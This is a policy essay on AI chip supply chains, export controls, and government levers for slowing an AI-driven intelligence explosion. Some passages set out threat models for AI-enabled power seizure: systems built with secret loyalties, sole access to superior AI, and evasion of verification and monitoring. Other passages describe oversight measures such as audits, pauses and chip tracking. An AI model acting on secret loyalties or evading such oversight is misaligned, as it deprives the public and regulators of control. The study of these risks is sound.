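Legal ownership is becoming a worse guide to who gets the next chip, because Nvidia has contracted for so much of its suppliers' future output. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026. Nvidia attributes the $111 billion added in the latest quarter mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It expects to receive $203 billion worth of the committed supply in the financial year ending in January 2028. By comparison, all the components in the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025, though Nvidia's commitments probably cover more than chip components.

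Nvidia also pays for its suppliers' factories. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six companies that make substrates and optical parts or package and test chips. The new capacity is due in 2027 and 2028. One of the six, the packaging company Amkor, has agreements worth nearly $3 billion, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). The substrate maker Kinsus will reserve more than 3.5 times as much capacity for Nvidia as it does now. NVIDIA (2026) says its agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics pay for expansion at existing factories.

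A rival chip designer might be unable to use a packaging plant's spare capacity because Nvidia has reserved it. But Nvidia doesn't control such plants, because the suppliers own them and the local government has authority over them. If either stopped deliveries, Nvidia could sue but couldn't make chips.

The claim that Nvidia will have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output by 2027 comes from Patel's interviewer, who was recalling SemiAnalysis data. Patel himself said only that Nvidia was getting the majority. Chiam and colleagues expect all AI products together, including general-purpose processors and network chips, to take 86% of that output in 2027. A 70% share for Nvidia would leave 16% for Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and everyone else in AI, just as all of them move to 3 nanometres. An earlier SemiAnalysis model also projected that Nvidia would not overtake Apple in 3-nanometre wafers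 until the last quarter of 2027, which is incompatible with a 70% share over the whole year. AI orders have grown since then, so a majority for Nvidia is plausible, but the 70% figure needs better support.

TSMC's manufacturing capacity limits even Nvidia. NOWnews' *台積電產能達極限3奈米吃緊！外媒：輝達被迫下調Rubin Ultra產量* relays a South Korean newspaper report that Nvidia has lowered its production plans for Rubin Ultra, a 3-nanometre chip due in late 2027, and will make more of the older Blackwell chips instead.

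The same kind of arrangement ties AI companies to Nvidia. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed payments for nine data centre buildings in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion. In return, the buildings will house only Nvidia's systems, with some exceptions, so OpenAI will have little freedom to install Jalapeño there. The buildings will have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, more than twice what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. The deal gives Nvidia a captive customer, but Nvidia now has a strong reason to keep OpenAI in business and can't easily refuse it chips.

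Another investment within the chain is ASML's stake in the French AI company Mistral. A revaluation of that stake added about €510 million to ASML's profit in the third quarter.

### China's chip chain

China is building the domestic capacity to do each of these steps under one government. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them, CXMT makes memory, and several groups are working on lithography.

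China's foundries are growing but losing market share. SMIC's sales rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, faster than those of any other large foundry. But China's three largest foundries together had 8.5% of the world market, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have mostly added capacity for older kinds of chips, while the market has grown fastest in the advanced processes that they can't yet run at scale.

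CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint expects that share to fall as South Korean HBM4 deliveries increase. CXMT doesn't appear in the published HBM market shares, and American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying HBM elsewhere. Huawei makes up for some of its disadvantage by joining two pieces of silicon into one chip, but Nvidia also does this and has better silicon.

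China's chipmakers and ASML also depend on each other. As of March 2026, Patel said, all of China's production at 7 and 14 nanometres relied on older lithography machines from ASML. China bought 23% of ASML's equipment in the third quarter, and ASML expects China to account for about a fifth of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion. ASML would lose that income if it stopped supplying China, which helps explain why governments, not the company, have decided what it may sell.

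Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. If China needs the five to seven years that ASML needed, mass production would begin between 2030 and 2032. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not many. He also expects it to make perhaps 100 machines a year of the older type, though he calls that number a shot in the dark.

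China has some leverage in return. Nvidia buys circuit boards from Victory Giant, a Chinese company, and many of the industry's boards come from China. Other countries could replace these suppliers much sooner than China could replace EUV, but an interruption would still delay finished systems for months.

Patel thinks China could catch up if AI takes until the mid-2030s to become transformative. If AI becomes transformative sooner, he expects the United States to stay ahead, because Chinese AI companies are adding computing capacity far more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic.

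### Power in each type of explosion

Davidson and colleagues argue that who controls an intelligence explosion depends on which of the three feedback loops drive it. Whoever owns the existing AI chips and the best algorithms would control a software-only explosion, most likely in the United States and perhaps inside a single company. If the explosion also needed better chips, the owners of the supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain indirect influence. If it also needed more factories, mines and power stations, power would be spread most widely, with larger roles for China and the Gulf states.

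The chips and the algorithms usually have different owners, so the first part of the pattern needs correcting. OpenAI or Anthropic could run a software-only explosion only as long as its cloud providers allowed it. Google, Meta and SpaceX don't need such permission, and Google has by far the most chips of the three. All of these companies, including the cloud providers, are American, so the pattern holds better for countries than for owners.

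How fast software improves determines which kind of ownership matters more. OpenAI uses roughly an eighth of the world's AI computing. The table shows OpenAI's share of the world's effective compute if all other AI chips run software some months behind OpenAI's and software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace.

| Pace of software progress | Rivals three months behind | Rivals one month behind |
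|---|---|---|
| Today's | 18% | 14% |
| Three times faster | 36% | 18% |
| Ten times faster | 94% | 40% |

At today's pace, a three-month lead makes little difference and the owners of chips have the advantage. At ten times that pace, the same lead gives a hundredfold advantage in software, so a leading company with an eighth of the chips has more effective compute than everyone else combined. This supports Davidson and colleagues on concentration. It also means that a company can win without owning the most chips, as long as it has the best algorithms, keeps them from rivals and can go on using the chips it rents.

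If an intelligence explosion depends on better chips, suppliers gain influence, some more than others. TSMC and the memory makers could interrupt each new generation of chips within a few months. ASML could do so only if the new designs needed new machines, because foundries would otherwise use the ones they have. Most of the added influence would therefore belong to three companies in Taiwan and South Korea. These companies could block new chips, but they would get access to the AI that runs on them only if they made it a condition of sale. Contracts that already commit output through 2028 make such a condition harder to impose.

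An explosion that relied on new factories would involve thousands of companies, which is the best case for a wide distribution of power. But if most of those companies are in one country and obey one government, that government has the power, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that authoritarian states would have an advantage in building quickly. Automation also removes a check on power that worked in earlier industrial booms, because miners, builders and technicians can strike and robots presumably would not.

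### A small group with the best AI

Concentrated control is most dangerous if the people who have it try to keep it for good. In the past, people trying to seize power needed many others to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials, whose refusal stopped many attempts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. Leaders might replace people with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project might build secret loyalties into systems that the army or the government later uses. Or a few insiders might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

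A software-only explosion makes sole access the easiest route. The group would need a large lead, but if AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a lead of months would be enough. ASML and TSMC could not act in time to stop it. The data center's owner could switch off the chips if it noticed something wrong and was separate from the AI company. Employees might object or warn outsiders, but fewer of them would know what was happening once AI did most of the research.

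Such a lead is hard to get today because at least three frontier AI companies have comparable amounts of computing power, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind those companies' models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, which is more relevant to a seizure of power than average performance.

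Rivals stay close partly by copying. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and train on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Patel expects distillation to get harder because AI companies increasingly sell finished work and hide the reasoning that produced it.

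If a company kept its best model to itself, its rivals couldn't distil it. Raschka's three-month figure is also the gap to released models, and the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it on a large scale, and five American companies own most of those chips.

If software improved ten times as fast, open-weight developers would have to follow within about nine days to keep the capability gap as small as it is now.

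## How governments can act through the chip supply

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. Sellers can refuse to supply chips and customs officers can hold them back, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying and can't be recalled. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, so officials can find the building. Officials can also count chips and work out how much computing they provide. At several steps of chip production, one or two firms supply nearly everyone.

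Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms as hard to find and to keep from others, and finished models as hard to find or measure. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, so they want governments to watch companies during model development as well as afterwards. A US executive order of October 2023 had already required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

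Large data centres are much easier to find than single chips, because a gigawatt site needs its own power lines, while smugglers can move a few servers by truck. But finding a site doesn't reveal what its machines are doing, and Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres hold ordinary servers, not AI supercomputers.

### How soon a halt reaches the data centres

A government can stop supply at any step it has authority over, and the delays are the same as when a company refuses to supply its customers. The table also shows the effect on the amount of installed computing.

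| What the government stops | When data centres notice | Installed computing a year after the order, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of EUV machines | After more than a year | Unchanged |
| Logic wafers | After about 16 weeks | 48% lower |
| Packaging or HBM | After about 8 weeks | 55% lower |
| Sales of finished chips | At the next delivery | 62% lower |
| Chips already running | The same day | Lower by whatever share it switches off |

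The last column assumes that installed computing would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, the latest figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026). If a halt takes effect after d years, then

computing compared with trend = 2.6^d ÷ 2.6

For packaging, d is 8 ÷ 52. The stock grows for eight more weeks, stops, and ends the year at 45% of trend.

An order's effect would also depend on its wording. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the time from a finished logic wafer to a finished chip at about 10 weeks, so an order that stopped foundries from delivering finished wafers would start to reduce chip supply after about 10 weeks. An order that only banned starting new wafers would let foundries finish those already in production. That would add 14 to 20 weeks, for a total delay of about half a year. After a year, the first order would leave computing power 54% below trend, and the second would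 leave it 38% below.

Stockpiles add a little more delay. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs with almost three times the computing power of that stockpile, so a reserve of that size would meet world demand for a few weeks at most.

If ASML delivered none of the roughly 85 EUV machines it plans to deliver in 2027, chipmakers would have about 340 at the end of that year instead of 425, a fifth fewer. The shortfall would reach data centres later, only after the time when those machines would have been installed and producing wafers.

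The Netherlands would therefore need a year or more to stop an American company's automated research. Taiwan and South Korea could cut off new chips within months. Only the United States, or another country where the data centres are, could stop the research the same day.

### A year without new chips

If governments blocked every delivery of new AI chips for one year, the world would end the year with the computing it started with, minus whatever wore out, instead of 2.6 times as much. Total computing would be 62% below trend, or 67% below at the threefold growth that Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

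How long the gap lasted would depend on what the factories did that year. If they also stopped expanding, the stock would stay a year behind its old path. If they kept expanding but made no chips, deliveries would resume at the higher rate, and the shortfall would shrink to 24% after another year and 9% after two. If they kept making chips and stored them, the gap would close as fast as data centres could install them.

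The missing chips would do little to slow a software-only explosion. Making up for a 2.6-fold loss of computing takes about 1.4 doublings of software efficiency. That is about six months at today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, or 19 days at ten times that pace. The leading company could also rent more of the existing chips, since the five largest frontier AI companies probably use less than half of them.

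If researchers can't learn much without more experiments, a ban on new chips would help the software loop fade. In Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, the loop dies out when computing power stops growing. Even then, the company would keep the progress it had made, and its AI researchers would keep working.

An explosion that depends on new chips would lose much more. A one-year stop would prevent up to three rounds of chip design as well as production of the chips themselves. It would also lower the sum in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' six-year simulation from 1.33 to exactly 1, leaving only the contribution of software research. Growth would therefore no longer speed up while the stop lasted.

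### Memory and chips for China

American export controls on China are the main real-world test of these powers. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion. New American limits then effectively closed that market, according to Epoch AI. At eight stacks per chip, that month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips. Buyers who expect a ban can stock up, which delays its effect for longer than the production schedule suggests.

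China still has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. This gap is consistent with the controls working, but the comparison covers only two sites and can't separate the effect of the controls from weaknesses that Chinese chipmakers would have had anyway.

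The US government loosened its limits on finished chips in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then replaced its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making more for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that exports may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and that chips entering the United States on their way to China are subject to a 25% tariff. The chips must pass through the United States because an independent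 laboratory there has to test them first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that applications to export the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

The test of spare foundry capacity may measure the wrong input, because a company could pass it and still take scarce memory from American customers. Foundries make logic wafers, but packaging and memory were in shorter supply in 2025. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If all of them were H200s, with 141 gigabytes of HBM each, their memory would be enough for about 430,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

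Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* interprets the condition as covering semiconductor capacity in general, and suggests checking it by converting chip numbers into wafers, packaging and memory. That would be a better test than relying on the exporter's own statement, but it can't recover capacity the exporter has already used. Chips from Nvidia's existing stock would pass easily because they need no new production, although when Nvidia made them, it could have put their memory into newer chips instead.

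### Refusals, rentals and smuggling

China was the next to refuse. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Beijing wanted its technology companies to buy domestic processors. Eastland (2025) had reported in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* that China was weighing up to $70 billion in incentives for its own chip industry. Nvidia argued that years of excessive controls had helped its foreign competitors. That may be partly true, but China kept pushing for independence after the controls loosened, so loosening them doesn't simply undo the effect.

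Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to October 2026, then announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His reaction suggests that rented chips had mattered. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no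 loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures without naming any.

Some chips reach China through smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks each did more than $100 million of business. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China.

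Smuggling worth three billion dollars over two years equals about 3% of what Nvidia's data centre business now sells in a quarter. Smuggling at that scale can supply a good AI laboratory, but not an AI industry the size of America's. It matters more for any future agreement on limits, because a few hidden clusters might be enough to break the agreement.

### Export controls on an American company's models

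In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

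The government thus got two models off the market much faster than it could have by withholding chips. But an order to withdraw a model from customers doesn't by itself stop the company from using it for research. It may even help that research by freeing chips that were serving customers. To restrain a software-only explosion, a licence would have to cover a company's internal use of its own models.

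It would also need published rules. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not say how the framework operates. Unless the rules are published, companies can't prepare to meet them, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply them equally to everyone.

### Chip-location bills in December 2026

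Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act to help enforce the controls. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters equip advanced AI chips with a way to track their location or monitor inventories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that manufacturers would also have to share credible information about diverted chips.

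As of December 4 the bill wasn't law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two others to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill has a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, over the objections of the White House adviser David Sacks (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. It would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then impose controls on foreign companies such as ASML. Under the latest text, those companies would need American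 permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned servicing.

Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where processors are. Location data would help catch a server moved from Malaysia to China, but it wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting the server in Malaysia, or that an American company was using its own chips to automate AI research.

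### Reporting on automated research

Evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun would first appear inside a frontier AI company. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard reports from such companies on how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of the spending breakdown.

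Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what companies must report. That could change in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is expanding her FRONTIER Act to include disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models.

Reports can be late or misleading, and may leak commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could work inside some companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An inspector could see a change in the research before the next report was due. The inspector would still need the expertise to understand the change, and AI might be doing most of the research by then.

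Their next proposal is to limit how fast automated research can grow. A company might have to show that its monitoring is adequate before it continues, or keep capability gains below a set amount in a given period. It might also have to run its automated researchers on isolated networks. Data centre operators and governments would prepare to pause particular research workloads while leaving customers' services running. But an operator may not know which of the machines it rents out are doing research, so it would need the AI company's cooperation or a technical way to check.

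Chan and colleagues accept that slowing AI progress might delay medical cures by years. They want governments to prepare the powers now, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had started, and to use them when the evidence calls for it.

### Waiting between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

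The wait would set a minimum length for each cycle of improvement, and Ord's analysis shows that such a minimum can keep growth from becoming infinite. It could also slow the earlier stages. With returns to research of 1.5, ten doublings of software quality take 1.6 years. If a company had to wait 60 to 90 days after every doubling and made no progress meanwhile, the ten doublings would take between three and a little over four years. The actual delay would be smaller, because older models could continue the research.

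The length of the delay depends largely on how the law defines a "much stronger" model. If it meant a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a company would wait only once over all ten doublings. If it compared each model only with the one before, a company could take many small steps and never wait. Regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last approved model, using tests that the company couldn't easily game.

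Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. Applying the rules only to frontier companies would address part of this objection, but not the worry that a country that waits will fall behind one that doesn't.

### Checking what other countries' chips are doing

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they can check that their rivals obey it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that each data centre ran the programs its owner declared and that nobody has undeclared data centres. The paper covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, and describes six verification methods that could back each other up.

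Three of the methods are technical. Security features in the chips could keep a record of what they run. Separate devices could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared program. Or inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work on trusted computers, then use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the data centre's work. If the meters show that 10,000 chips worked for 30 days, but the declared jobs cover only 24 of those days, the owner has to explain the other 60,000 chip-days.

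The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could start these soonest. But a small, loyal group might keep a secret, and automated research reduces the number of people who need to know it.

Much of the equipment for checking compliance didn't exist when Baker and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. States would also have to trust the equipment, but a chipmaker could hide a back door in a chip, and a device that reads a company's data could be used to steal its model. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides inspect, and methods that show whether a program complies without revealing the program. They found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but say that rivals could probably get around the technical methods until research and testing advance substantially.

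Location tracking would help inspectors detect undeclared data centres by letting them compare the chips they find with the chips factories have made. The smuggled servers show that current records are far from making this possible.

### Spreading the supply chain

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to keep access to frontier AI, so that no small group can gain lasting control.

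Spreading chip production across countries can increase or reduce a government's power to stop others, depending on whether countries divide the steps among themselves or duplicate them. Today the steps are divided, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each have something close to a veto over new chips. If every country built its own foundries and memory plants instead, none could cut off the rest. That would protect countries from blackmail but make a joint halt harder, because all of them would have to agree to it.

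New chip factories would take years to build and would give governments little control over a software-only explosion. Data centres are faster to build and matter more in that scenario. If a frontier AI company ran half its research in Canada and half in France, each host government could shut down half of that research within a day. The company could avoid this by keeping its most important work in its home country, unless the host governments let it build data centres only if it ran a share of that work there.

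A factory's location doesn't determine who controls it, either. The Match Act would let the United States impose its rules on a Dutch company after negotiations with the Netherlands, and American companies design most of the AI chips in foreign data centres. Allies would gain real independence only if their own laws and contracts gave them a say that the United States couldn't override.

### When a government favours one company

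A government that can slow AI research can also choose which companies to slow. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Suppose the government pauses every other company for three months while the favoured one, with an eighth of the world's chips, improves its software at ten times today's pace. The favoured company would then have about 94% of the world's effective compute.

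A government could favour one company without an openly partial law. It could approve that company's models in a day and a rival's in three months, or set a regulatory threshold just above its favourite's size. In June 2026 the US administration made Anthropic withdraw models it had already released, while OpenAI only had to limit a new one. The models and their risks may have justified the difference, but outsiders can't tell because the administration has kept its framework secret.

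Decisions about chips already involve close personal and commercial ties. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November. They also report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his export decisions. The investigation doesn't prove that they did, but the possibility of such a conflict is a reason not to give a single department sole control over the chip supply.

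Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement that works through the chips. Sastry and colleagues would add procedural safeguards and exempt small-scale computing. Extra approvals take time, and if progress were ten times faster than today, a week of argument would allow as much progress as ten weeks does now. Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on the evidence that would trigger a short pause for every company, and requiring wider approval to extend it.

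### Better software wears down limits on chips

Limits on computing power also weaken over time, because the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by roughly a factor of three each year. The table uses the example of a model that needs 100,000 chips today.

| Time from now | Chips needed at today's pace | Chips needed at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 100,000 |
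| Four months | 69,000 | 2,600 |
| One year | 33,000 | 2 |
| Three years | 3,700 | Fewer than 1 |

The last figures in the fast column show where the arithmetic leads and are not forecasts, because software would run into other limits first. But in that column, the model needs so few chips within months that inspectors looking for thousands might miss it. Lowering the threshold each year would keep the model covered by the rules, but governments would then have to monitor universities, hospitals and eventually small businesses.

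Thresholds may remain useful for longer than this. The Transformer's advantage over older networks was much smaller in small training runs, so some of the improvement available to a frontier AI company won't help someone with a few hundred chips. Better software also makes a large stock of chips more useful, and the leading companies will want as many as they can get. A limit on chips can therefore keep covering the leading companies, though it will miss those who repeat their work a year or two later.
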